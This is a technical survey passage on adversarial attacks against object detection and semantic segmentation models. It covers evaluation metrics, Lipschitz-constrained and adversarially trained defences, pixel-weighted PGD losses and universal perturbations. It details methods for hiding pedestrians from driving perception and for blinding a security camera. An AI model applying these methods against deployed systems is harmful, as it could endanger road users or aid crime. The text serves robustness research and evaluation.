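These results all use mAP, which can fall even if the detector still finds every object. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens when an adversarial patch is supposed to hide a pedestrian. The detector may replace one good box with several fragments, none of which has an IoU of 0.5 with the true box. Or it may report a single box that covers only part of the person, such as the upper body. In both cases mAP counts the person as missed and the reported boxes as false positives. But the boxes would still give a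 car reason to stop, so Cao and colleagues argue that the attack has failed.

The practical attack success rate (PASR) is a proposed metric for attacks that hide people from a detector. It is the share of images in which the attack hides at least one person, leaving out images where the detector found nobody before the attack. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps their true box at all.

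Chow and colleagues had earlier defined a separate success rate for each kind of error:

- for vanishing, the share of originally detected objects that no longer have a sufficiently overlapping box
- for fabrication, the share of images in which the detector reports more objects than before
- for mislabelling, the share of originally detected objects that still have a sufficiently overlapping box, now with the chosen wrong label.

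Suppose an image shows two pedestrians standing apart, and the detector finds both before the attack. The table compares the measures for three possible results, at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Result of the attack | Average precision | Vanishing rate | Fabrication | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes shrink to the top 45% of the body | 0 | 100% | no | failure |
| One of the two boxes disappears | 0.5 | 50% | no | success |
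| Both boxes remain, and false boxes appear, ranked first and third by confidence | 0.5 | 0% | yes | failure |

Average precision is lowest in the first row, although the detector still responds to both people. The other two rows have the same average precision as each other, although only one of those attacks hides someone. Chow and colleagues' vanishing rate distinguishes the second row from the third, but it still counts the shrunken boxes as missed objects.

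PASR has the opposite bias. A box that touches only a pedestrian's foot counts as a detection, and so does a false box that overlaps the person. One huge false box over the whole image would reduce PASR to zero. False boxes can also be dangerous, since a car that brakes for an imaginary obstacle can cause an accident. PASR is a good measure of whether the detector misses people, but an attack designed to create false objects needs a different measure.

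The choice of measure also affects how an attack should work. Lowering only a box's confidence may leave a less accurate box that still reveals the person. In a pilot experiment, Cao and colleagues reduced only the IoU, to about 0.6, but this never hid the person because the detector remained confident. Their final loss is based on the product of objectness, class score and IoU. The resulting patches reached a PASR of up to 52% on detectors not used to train them.

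The problem is greater for results on COCO, where mAP is an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A box with an IoU of 0.72 passes only five of them, so boxes that are slightly off can halve the score. Very low scores are easier to interpret. The attention attack on DETR-R50 left an mAP of 0.97%, so the score at the 0.50 threshold can't exceed 9.7%. The attack therefore did more than shift the boxes slightly, but the mAP doesn't show how many objects vanished and how many received a wrong label or a badly placed box.

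### What robust training recovers

Adversarial training works for detectors much as it does for classifiers, except that the attack raises the detection loss. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* used perturbations that raise either the classification loss or the box loss.

Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, combined this training method with a different defence, which limits how strongly a model can react to any small change. A function g is L-Lipschitz if

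‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

for every x and δ. The constants of successive layers multiply. If three layers each have a constant of 2, a perturbation of length 0.5 could change the output by up to 8 × 0.5 = 4. If each has a constant of 1, the output can change by at most 0.5.

LipSSD is a version of SSD in which almost every layer up to the class scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The part that predicts box coordinates is unconstrained, because it isn't clear how well constrained networks can predict such values. LipSSD also keeps the usual confidence threshold and NMS. It therefore has no guarantee about its final detections, and its robustness has been shown only by experiment. A second version, SLipSSD, relaxes the limit to improve performance on ordinary images.

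The experiments used ℓ2 budgets. On Pascal VOC images resized to 300 × 300 pixels, a budget of 3 spread evenly would change each value by about 1.5/255, and a budget of 5 by about 2.5/255. Changing every value by 8/255 would give an ℓ2 length of 16.3, so these tests are much milder than the attacks on transformers described above.

At a budget of 3, the strongest of six attacks reduced an ordinary SSD's mAP from 78.7% to 0.0%. LipSSD's mAP was at least 16.6% under each attack, but only 56.6% on unaltered images, 22 points below the ordinary SSD's. SLipSSD's mAP was 65.1% on unaltered images and at least 7.0% under each attack.

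The next table gives results in per cent at a budget of 5. The first two attacks are PGD on the classification loss and PGD on the box loss, the two kinds used in adversarial training. The last column gives the lowest of the six scores under attack.

| Model | No attack | Class loss | Box loss | DAG | Fabrication | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
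| SSD, adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 | 15.1 |
| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.6 | 0.7 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 | 13.2 |

Adversarial training and SLipSSD lowered the score on unaltered images by similar amounts, 14.6 and 13.6 points, but adversarial training recovered far more at this budget. Lébé and colleagues emphasise that combining the two helped against the four attacks not used in training, by up to 15 points. But the combination did worse on the attacks used in training, and its lowest score was slightly below that of adversarial training alone. An attacker who can choose the attack would therefore do slightly more damage to the combined model.

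How much adversarial training lowers the score on unaltered images also depends on details of the training. The first model closely followed the original method, including its batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network. It scored only 46.6% on unaltered images. Removing batch normalisation and changing the optimiser raised the score to 64.1% and improved robustness against all six attacks.

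On easier tasks, constrained models lost little or no performance on unaltered images. On KITTI's driving scenes, SLipSSD scored 80.0% on unaltered images and the ordinary SSD scored 79.8%. Under attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 1, SLipSSD still scored at least 53.8%, while the SSD fell as low as 20.9%. LipSSD scored 76.8% on unaltered images and at least 65.3% under the same attacks. These images are 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, so a budget of 1 spread evenly changes each value by only about a seventh of 1/255.

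Training LipSSD takes about twice as long as training an ordinary SSD, and the constraints rule out the usual pretrained weights, but the finished model runs at normal speed. The method doesn't yet extend to DETR or DINO, because nobody has found a satisfactory way to limit the Lipschitz constant of self-attention.

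## Attacking semantic segmentation

The obvious way to attack a semantic segmentation model is to run PGD on its training loss, the average cross-entropy over all pixels. This works but needs many steps. In *SegPGD*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained PSPNet, a segmentation model, on Cityscapes and then attacked it with PGD at 8/255. Its mIoU was 71.3% on unaltered images, and the table shows how this fell as the attack ran longer.

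| PGD steps | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU (%) | 28.8 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 |

A tester who stopped after 10 steps would report a score seven times as high as one who continued to 100.

Slow attacks led some early researchers to overestimate the robustness of segmentation models. Arnab, Miksik and Torr's extensive 2017 study, *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, used FGSM and an iterative version of it. Gu and colleagues describe the study as evidence, at the time, that ordinary segmentation models are inherently robust. According to Rony and colleagues, the models in the study kept an mIoU of about 50% at a perturbation budget of 1/255. Rony and colleagues' own attack reduced the mIoU of a newer Cityscapes model to 2.1% with changes of at most 0.55/255. Mao and colleagues calculated that the gradients of different pixels partly cancel,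 but much of the apparent robustness seems to have come from the loss used in the attacks.

### Why cross-entropy wastes effort

Suppose a model has only two classes, and p is the probability it gives to a pixel's correct class. The size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to that pixel's logits is proportional to 1 − p. This factor is 0.1 for a pixel that the model labels correctly with p = 0.9, and 0.99 for a pixel that the attack has already flipped, with p = 0.01. The attack changes the image based on the summed effects of all the pixels, so the flipped pixel counts about ten times as much as the one that is still labeled correctly.

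The imbalance grows as the attack flips more pixels. Let p be the probability the model gives a pixel's correct class. If 80 pixels out of 100 have p = 0.01 and the other 20 have p = 0.9, the flipped pixels account for 97.5% of the loss gradient, summed in magnitude over the correct-class logits. The loss is also a poor measure of how many pixels have flipped. Lowering p from 0.01 to 0.0001 at a flipped pixel raises its cross-entropy by 4.6 without changing its label, while lowering p from 0.9 to 0.49 at a correct pixel flips the label but raises the cross-entropy by only 0.6. An attack on a classifier avoids this problem because it can stop as soon as the single prediction is wrong.

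With more than two classes, the length of the gradient also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability, 1 − p, among the wrong classes. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) showed in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* that for K classes the squared length lies between (1 − p)² · K/(K − 1) and (1 − p)² + (1 − p). Both bounds rise as p falls, so cross-entropy still gives the most weight to the pixels that the model already gets most badly wrong.

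### Weighting the pixels

Several attacks use PGD but multiply each pixel's cross-entropy gradient by a weight. PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

**SegPGD** gives correct pixels a weight of 1 − λ and misclassified pixels a weight of λ. At step t of T,

λ = (t − 1) / 2T,

which rises from 0 at the first step to almost 0.5 at the last. Keeping λ at 0 throughout would ignore misclassified pixels, as DAG does. Gu and colleagues found that this worked less well, because the model may go back to the correct label for a pixel that the attack ignores. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 also did worse than the schedule.

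**CosPGD** (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) weights each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the model's probabilities for that pixel and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This equals the correct class's probability divided by the Euclidean length of the probability vector. The weight changes smoothly with the model's confidence, whereas SegPGD's weight jumps when the predicted label changes. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that such jumps make the search unstable, and they measured fewer reversals of the gradient's direction with CosPGD. The attack also works on tasks such as optical flow, the estimation of each pixel's motion between two video frames, where pixels can't simply be divided into correct and incorrect.

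**Masked cross-entropy**, from Croce and colleagues, gives correctly classified pixels a weight of 1 and misclassified pixels a weight of 0. This focuses the attack entirely on pixels that are still correct, but it has the same drawback as SegPGD with λ = 0.

**Jensen–Shannon divergence**, from the same paper, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label by comparing each with their average. It can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), which limits how much any one pixel can add to the total loss. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by ½ p ln(1 + 1/p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. This weight approaches 0 as p approaches 0.

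**The Tsallis loss**, which Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, introduced to these attacks, has an adjustable parameter q:

L_q = (1 − p^(1−q)) / (1 − q).

The gradient of TsallisPGD's loss is the cross-entropy gradient times p^(1−q), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. As q approaches 1, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Lower values of q shift weight towards pixels that the model labels correctly with high confidence. With two classes, the gradient with respect to the logits is largest at p = (1 − q)/(2 − q), which is 0.75 for q = −2 and 0.5 for q = 0. TsallisPGD raises q linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack.

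The next table shows each weight applied to the two pixels from the example. The last column is the correct pixel's pull divided by the misclassified pixel's.

| Attack loss | Weight at p = 0.9 | Weight at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.9 | Pull at p = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.990 | 0.1 |
| SegPGD, first step | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | no limit |
| SegPGD, halfway | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.248 | 0.3 |
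| SegPGD, last step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.495 | 0.1 |
| CosPGD | 0.994 | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.010 | 9.9 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | no limit |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.336 | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.023 | 1.5 |
| Tsallis, q = −2 (start) | 0.729 | 0.000001 | 0.073 | 0.000001 | 74,000 |
| Tsallis, q = −0.5 (halfway) | 0.854 | 0.001 | 0.085 | 0.001 | 86 |
| Tsallis, q = 1 (end) | 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.990 | 0.1 |

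SegPGD and TsallisPGD both end with plain cross-entropy but approach it at different rates. For these two pixels, SegPGD favours the correctly classified one for the first 18% of the steps, while TsallisPGD does so for the first 83%.

CosPGD looks similar to the Tsallis loss with q = 0, whose weights would be 0.9 and 0.01. The two can differ when there are more classes. Suppose p is 0.3. If the model spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over 20 other classes, the pixel is still classified correctly, and CosPGD gives it a weight of 0.89. If one wrong class gets all of the 0.7, the pixel is misclassified and its weight is 0.39. The Tsallis and Jensen–Shannon weights depend only on p, so they are the same in both cases.

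The table treats CosPGD's weight as a constant, but the formula in the paper differentiates the product of the weight and the loss. Differentiating the weight too would reverse the pull on the misclassified pixel, to about 0.04 toward the correct class, because the product shrinks to zero as p does. An implementation therefore has to hold the weight fixed to get the effect shown here.

### Comparing the losses

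Matyasko and colleagues ran all six losses with the same optimiser, APGD, for 300 steps from a single random start. They also used a technique from Croce and colleagues, who had noticed that searches sometimes got stuck at the intended budget, ε, although larger budgets reduced accuracy to zero. The attack spends its first 90 steps at a budget of 2ε, the next 90 at 1.5ε and the last 120 at ε. After each reduction, it projects the perturbation into the smaller budget and continues. In Croce and colleagues' tests, this almost always beat both 300 steps at a constant budget and three runs of 100 steps.

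One tested model was an adversarially trained UPerNet, a segmentation network with a modern convolutional backbone. It had a pixel accuracy of 92.7% and an mIoU of 75.2% on unaltered Pascal VOC images. The table shows pixel accuracy, then mIoU, in per cent.

| Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.0 / 65.5 | 77.2 / 45.8 | 53.1 / 23.2 |
| SegPGD | 88.7 / 64.7 | 73.0 / 39.1 | 35.9 / 11.6 |
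| CosPGD | 88.8 / 65.0 | 73.1 / 40.1 | 34.6 / 12.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.0 / 41.5 | 38.4 / 15.2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2 / 65.8 | 73.8 / 40.4 | 31.5 / 10.1 |
| Tsallis, q from −2 to 1 | 88.7 / 64.7 | 72.8 / 39.0 | 30.7 / 9.7 |

The choice of loss changes pixel accuracy by only half a point at 4/255 but by 22 points at 12/255, where a tester who used cross-entropy would greatly overestimate the model's robustness. With the smaller budget, an attack can flip only a few pixels with any loss, so there are few misclassified pixels to misdirect the perturbation. With the larger budget, it can flip most of the image, and by the end more than half of the pixels may be pushing the perturbation in a useless direction.

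The gap between the losses narrows again once the budget is large enough to change the prediction at almost every pixel. On an ordinary PSPNet for Cityscapes, pixel accuracy at a budget of 0.25/255 was 22.1% under the cross-entropy attack and 6.5% under the masked-loss attack. At 1/255 it was 3.9% and 0.0%, respectively. The choice of loss therefore matters most at intermediate budgets, and the range that counts as intermediate depends on the model.

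TsallisPGD had the best average rank over 21 combinations of model and budget, and it achieved or tied for the lowest pixel accuracy in 16 of them. But its lead over the best alternative was often small. Croce and colleagues repeated the masked attack on their UPerNet with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.4 points at 8/255, so TsallisPGD's 0.2-point lead over SegPGD at that budget could easily be due to chance. TsallisPGD was weaker than two other attacks on a supposedly robust PSPNet for Cityscapes at 1/255, where it left an accuracy of 4.1%, compared with 3.0% for CosPGD and 2.7% for the masked loss.

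The optimiser can matter as much as the loss. In Croce and colleagues' earlier tests on what appears to be the same UPerNet, CosPGD reduced pixel accuracy to 56.6% at 12/255 and SegPGD reduced it to 45.3%. Both attacks used ordinary PGD with a constant budget, also for 300 steps. In the 2026 comparison, which used APGD and the shrinking budget, they reduced it to 34.6% and 35.9%. The implementations may differ too, since Croce and colleagues describe CosPGD with a sigmoid instead of softmax. Their results for the masked and Jensen–Shannon losses, which already used APGD and the shrinking budget, are within 0.2 points of the 2026 figures.

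### Why the best weight depends on the budget

Matyasko and colleagues chose a schedule for q because no fixed value was best everywhere. The next table gives the UPerNet's pixel accuracy, in per cent, for six fixed values. The last column combines the results of several of them.

| Budget | q = −3 | q = −2 | q = −1 | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 90.0 | 89.7 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |
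| 8/255 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| 12/255 | 32.3 | 31.6 | 31.5 | 34.2 | 38.5 | 52.4 | 27.2 |

As the budget grows, the best q falls from 0.5 to 0 and then to −1, which focuses the attack more on pixels that the model classifies correctly and confidently. Croce and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their own losses. The Jensen–Shannon loss, which still gives misclassified pixels some weight, did better at small budgets, and the masked loss did better at large ones. They suggest that a small perturbation leaves many flipped pixels close to the decision boundary, where they can easily flip back, while a large one pushes them far enough past the boundary that the attack can safely ignore them. This fits the results on the UPerNet, though the best q didn't fall with the budget on the Cityscapes model that Matyasko and colleagues tested.

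The schedule did slightly better than the best fixed value at all three budgets, so testers don't need to tune q for each model. Matyasko and colleagues chose the schedule from six candidates on separate validation images. Combining several fixed values gave even lower accuracy, 27.2% against 30.7% at 12/255, but required running several complete attacks. Different values seem to flip different pixels, and even the strongest single run in the comparison missed some that another run would have flipped.

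### Attacking small classes

An attack that changes the predicted labels of as many pixels as possible may still leave small objects correctly labelled. In an example from Agnihotri and colleagues, PGD and SegPGD made the model label almost the whole image as one class. The prediction remained correct in the one region where that class was present, but CosPGD changed it there too. On an ordinary DeepLabV3 model, 100 steps of PGD reduced the mIoU to 6.8%, SegPGD reduced it to 2.7%, and CosPGD brought it close to zero.

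The choice of which pixels to attack affects mIoU much more than accuracy. In the earlier scene with 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian, labelling everything as road gave 90% accuracy and an mIoU of 0.45. If an attack instead changes ten road pixels to pedestrian, accuracy is still 90%, but mIoU is 0.69.

mIoU is difficult to attack directly because benchmarks compute it over the whole test set, so the effect of one image depends on all the others. Croce and colleagues instead attack the average class accuracy, which is an upper limit on mIoU and a simple sum over pixels. Class accuracy is the share of a class's true pixels that the model labels correctly. The IoU of a class can't exceed it, because IoU also falls when other pixels are wrongly given that label. To lower the average class accuracy, the attack uses masked cross-entropy and divides each pixel's loss by the number of training-set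 pixels in its class. If the training set had the same proportions as the scene above, each pedestrian pixel would count nine times as much as a road pixel.

On the robust UPerNet at 12/255, this balanced loss reduced mIoU to 6.7%, compared with 10.3% for the ordinary masked loss. It left pixel accuracy higher, at 36.9% against 31.5%, so it flipped small regions at the expense of some large ones. At 4/255, the balanced loss was weaker than the masked loss on both metrics.

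Matyasko and colleagues left the balanced loss out of their comparison. In the two papers' results for the three robust models trained by Croce and colleagues, the balanced loss gave a lower mIoU than TsallisPGD in seven of nine cases. For example, at 8/255 it reduced the mIoU of Segmenter, a transformer, to 5.6%, compared with 7.6% for TsallisPGD. TsallisPGD is on average the strongest single attack in its paper, but someone who reports mIoU should also run the balanced loss.

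### ALMA prox: the smallest change that flips most pixels

The attacks above flip as many pixels as they can within a budget. ALMA prox, the minimum-norm attack by Rony and colleagues, looks for the smallest δ that flips at least 99% of them. It starts from the problem

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to dₙ < 0 for every labelled pixel n, and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

where dₙ is the difference-of-logits ratio with its sign reversed, so it is positive while pixel n is correct. The attack replaces each of these conditions by a penalty with its own multiplier, which sets the price of leaving that pixel correct. It adjusts the multipliers after every step, raising those of pixels that resist and lowering those of pixels that have flipped. A single run can therefore handle the two million conditions of a Cityscapes image.

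Two further devices keep so many conditions manageable:

- *Masking.* Some pixels are very hard to flip, and their multipliers would keep rising and enlarge the perturbation. ALMA prox gradually drops the hardest ones, up to 1% of the total by the last step. In a full-sized Cityscapes image, 1% is about 21,000 pixels. It also ignores pixels that have no label, such as the outlines of objects in Pascal VOC.
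- *Scaling.* A common factor between 0.1 and 1 multiplies all the conditions. It rises by about 2% after each step while fewer than 99% of the pixels have flipped, and otherwise falls by about 2%, which gives more weight to keeping δ small.

Plain gradient descent handles the ℓ∞ norm poorly, so ALMA prox alternates between a gradient step on the penalties and a proximal step, which trims the largest entries of δ to a common limit. The proximal step lowers this limit until the total amount trimmed equals the step's strength. For example, if δ has the entries 3, 2 and −0.5, in units of 1/255, and the strength is 1.5, the limit is 1.75 and the new entries are 1.75, 1.75 and −0.5. The attack finds the limit by a short numerical search that also keeps every pixel in the valid range.

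The median change for DeepLabV3+ on Cityscapes was 0.24/255, which shows how sensitive an ordinary model is, but saving the image in an 8-bit format would erase a change that small. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that neither their attack nor the others they tested produce valid 8-bit images. Their attack is also slow, taking about 24 hours at 500 steps per image to attack the Cityscapes validation set on the largest model.

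ALMA prox is much less reliable on robust models. Croce and colleagues compared it with APGD on the masked loss, using 160 Pascal VOC images and counting an attack as successful if it flipped 99% of the pixels. On an ordinary UPerNet, the two attacks performed about equally well. On the adversarially trained version, APGD succeeded on every image at 32/255, while ALMA prox failed on 77% of them, even with 500 steps to APGD's 300. Halmosi and Jelasity reported similar failures on other defended models. A large minimum perturbation found by ALMA prox may therefore mean only that the search missed a smaller one.

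With the 99% threshold, an attack could count as successful even if the model still labelled a pedestrian perfectly, because a pedestrian who takes up 100 × 200 pixels covers slightly less than 1% of a Cityscapes image.

### Aiming for a chosen map

An untargeted attack often produces nonsense, such as a living room full of scattered patches labelled "chair" and "TV monitor". Rony and colleagues point out that a system could easily detect and reject this. A targeted attack aims for a plausible segmentation map, so it has to give every pixel a specific label.

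For Pascal VOC, they used a target map that labels the whole image "background", so that the model detects no objects. Cityscapes has no background class, so they took the most common label at each position in the training images and smoothed the result into a typical street scene. The table gives the median ℓ∞ size, in units of 1/255, of the perturbations needed to make 99% of the pixels wrong (untargeted) or match the target (targeted) for DeepLabV3+ models. They ran PGD with a binary search over the budget. A value of 255 means that the attack failed on at least half of the images.

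| Attack | VOC, untargeted | VOC, targeted | Cityscapes, untargeted | Cityscapes, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 80.10 | 0.37 | 255 | 3.49 |
| PGD, difference of logits | 7.22 | 0.62 | 17.75 | 8.37 |
| DAG | 5.69 | 4.21 | 6.30 | 11.34 |
| FMN | 0.46 | 0.42 | 1.97 | 255 |
| ALMA prox | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.15 |

PGD on cross-entropy is the worst attack in both untargeted columns but the second best in both targeted ones. Rony and colleagues attribute the good results on Pascal VOC to most pixels already being background. That can't explain the results on Cityscapes, which I think come from the gradient. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy for the target class, so each pixel's pull on the gradient is 1 minus the probability of its target class. A pixel that already has its target label with a probability of 0.9 has a pull of 0.1, while a pixel at 0.01 has a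 pull of 0.99. The attack therefore concentrates on the pixels that still have to change, without any extra weighting.

CosPGD's targeted version strengthens this effect because it weights each pixel by 1 minus the cosine similarity to the target, which is 0.006 for the first pixel and 0.99 for the second. The Jensen–Shannon loss does the opposite, because its gradient vanishes when the target's probability is close to zero. Croce and colleagues nevertheless used it to make an ordinary model label whole images as "grass" or "sky" at 2/255. The same attack barely affected their robust model, though the choice of loss may explain some of that difference.

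### Erasing one class

A more selective attack removes one class, such as pedestrians, and leaves the rest of the map as it was. Rony and colleagues describe an earlier method that gives each erased pixel the label of the nearest pixel from another class. If a row of pixels reads road, road, four pedestrians, pavement, the two pedestrian pixels on the left become road and the two on the right become pavement. The attacker then minimises

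Σₙ −ln pₙ(y′ₙ),

where pₙ(y′ₙ) is the probability of pixel n's label on the new map. For most pixels the new label is the same as the old one, so the attack has to keep those predictions unchanged while it changes the others. The result looks natural because it fits the surrounding scene. Rony and colleagues chose other targets for their benchmark because it wasn't clear which class to erase in general.

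The share of pixels that match the new map is a misleading score for such an attack. Suppose the model labels an image perfectly and the attacker wants to erase the 100 × 200 pixel pedestrian. A perturbation of zero would score above 99%, because every pixel outside the pedestrian already matches the new map. A fair evaluation reports both the share of targeted pixels that lost their old label and the share of other pixels that kept theirs.

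### Using the attacks in training

A faster attack should also speed up adversarial training, which runs the attack on every batch. Gu and colleagues trained PSPNet on examples from either PGD or SegPGD, mixed equally with ordinary images. The table shows mIoU, in per cent, under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Attack steps in training | Cityscapes, PGD | Cityscapes, SegPGD | Pascal VOC, PGD | Pascal VOC, SegPGD |
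|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| 7 | 22.8 | 23.1 | 17.0 | 19.2 |

SegPGD helped in all four comparisons, but on Cityscapes its advantage almost disappeared with seven steps. Going from three to seven steps of ordinary PGD had a larger effect than changing the loss. Croce and colleagues also tried training with their own attack losses and found no improvement over cross-entropy. They had expected this for the Jensen–Shannon loss, since training has to correct the badly misclassified pixels that this loss ignores.

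Croce and colleagues gained much more by starting from a backbone adversarially trained to classify ImageNet photographs, instead of the usual backbone trained on the same task without attacks. The next table shows the effect on a UPerNet's pixel accuracy on Pascal VOC under an ensemble of their three attacks. Training used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and 50 passes through the data.

| Backbone at the start | Attack steps in training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
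|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 93.4 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 92.9 | 86.7 | 50.2 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 91.9 | 86.7 | 65.3 |
| Robust | 5 | 92.7 | 88.6 | 71.7 |

Training an ordinary backbone with two attack steps produced almost no robustness. Extending the training to 300 passes raised accuracy at 4/255 to 86.5%, but the robust backbone reached about the same accuracy in a sixth of the time. This comparison excludes the time needed to train the robust classifier, though several are publicly available.

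## Reusing a perturbation on other images and other models

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image and usually need the target model's gradients. Reusing a perturbation can remove either requirement. A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes a model's prediction on most images, so the attacker only has to add it to each new image. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes δ on a surrogate model and uses it against a target model whose gradients are unavailable.

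### One perturbation for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built a universal perturbation by running DeepFool on one image after another:

1. Start with δ = 0 and a collection of training images.
2. Take the next image x. If adding δ already changes the model's answer, move on to the next image.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that flips the answer on x + δ, and add it to δ.
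4. Project δ back into the budget.
5. Go through the collection repeatedly until δ fools a chosen share of the images.

Suppose each image has two pixels and the perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂) has an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. Image A flips when 2δ₁ + δ₂ reaches 0.10, image B when δ₂ reaches 0.04, and image C when 2δ₂ − δ₁ reaches 0.05. The shortest step that flips A is δ = (0.040, 0.020). Flipping B takes another 0.020 on the second pixel, which gives (0.040, 0.040). A small correction for C then gives (0.038, 0.044), which flips all three images. A fourth image that flips only when the first pixel becomes darker would conflict with A, so the method is designed to flip most images rather than all of them.

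Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a perturbation for each of six ImageNet classifiers, using 10,000 training images and a budget of 10/255. They tested the perturbations on 50,000 other images. The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of images whose predicted label changed, for four of the perturbations.

| Perturbation computed on | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
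|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3 | 47.7 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 48.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8 | 78.9 | 39.2 | 39.8 | 45.5 |
| VGG-19 | 57.2 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 45.5 | 84.0 |

Each perturbation worked best on the model it was computed for, but also changed at least 39% of every other model's predictions. The perturbation for VGG-19 was almost as effective on VGG-16, a very similar network. The images used to compute a perturbation don't need to cover every class. A perturbation computed for GoogLeNet from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled the network on more than 30% of new images.

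Universal perturbations must exploit something that different images have in common. If the decision boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise that fools the model. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that such noise would need an ℓ2 length of about 20,000 on the 0 to 255 scale. Their universal perturbation for CaffeNet had a length of 2,000 and fooled the model on 85% of images, while random noise of that length fooled it on 10%.

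They then computed the shortest path from each of many images to the decision boundary and found that most of these paths lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector of norm 2,000 from the space spanned by the 100 main directions fooled 38% of new images. The boundaries near different images are therefore oriented in related directions. The universal perturbation also moved images from many classes to the same few "dominant" labels, which nobody had chosen in advance.

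Training on universal perturbations gave little protection. Fine-tuning one network on a pool of ten such perturbations lowered the fooling rate of a newly computed one from 93.7% to 76.2%. After a second round of fine-tuning, the rate was 80.0%.

A simpler method treats δ like a set of weights and trains it by gradient ascent. For each batch of images, it updates

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(average of ∇ₓL(x + δ, y) over the batch)),

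where the clipping keeps every entry between −ε and ε. This is PGD with a gradient averaged over images. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, used this approach and capped the loss of each image, because otherwise a few badly misclassified images could dominate the average. Akhtar and Mian also describe methods that use very few images, or none at all.

### A fixed street scene, and streets without pedestrians

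In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) computed a universal perturbation that makes FCN-8s, an early segmentation network, output a chosen segmentation map. The network was trained on Cityscapes. They used 60 gradient steps of size 1/255 to lower the cross-entropy for the chosen map, averaged over the training images. They excluded from the loss any pixel that already had the desired label with a confidence above 0.75, so that it would not compete with pixels that still had to change.

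One experiment used a perturbation δ designed to make the network output the same street scene for every image. An attacker might use such a perturbation on a fixed security camera to hide a burglary. The table shows the percentage of output pixels that matched the target scene on images not used to compute δ.

| Budget | 2/255 | 5/255 | 10/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels matching the target | 60.9 | 80.3 | 91.0 | 96.3 |

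Street scenes have similar layouts, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides, so some pixels would match the target even without an attack. At 10/255, however, the predicted maps were almost the same for completely different streets. The perturbation resembled the target scene, with horizontal and vertical edges where the target has buildings.

A second perturbation removed pedestrians from the segmentation map and kept the rest, using the same kind of target map as the class-erasing attack described earlier. Pedestrians cover little of most images, so the loss has to give their pixels extra weight. With equal weights, the attack hid only 41% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the others. When each pedestrian pixel counted 9,999 times as much as a background pixel, it hid 92% and preserved 86%. Metzen and colleagues concede that this changes enough of the background that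 a person who inspected the maps closely would probably become suspicious.

A perturbation that sets each pixel separately can easily overfit a small training set. To limit overfitting, the pedestrian attack repeated one 512 × 512 pattern across each 1,024 × 512 image. Smaller patterns hid more pedestrians in new images but did more damage to the background.

Both perturbations also worked on CamVid, another collection of street scenes, where the second one hid 84.5% of pedestrian pixels. The fixed-scene perturbation was less successful on another model, PSPNet. It caused many errors, lowering PSPNet's mIoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output overlapped with the attacker's intended scene by only 9.5%.

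### Why a perturbation may fail on the next model

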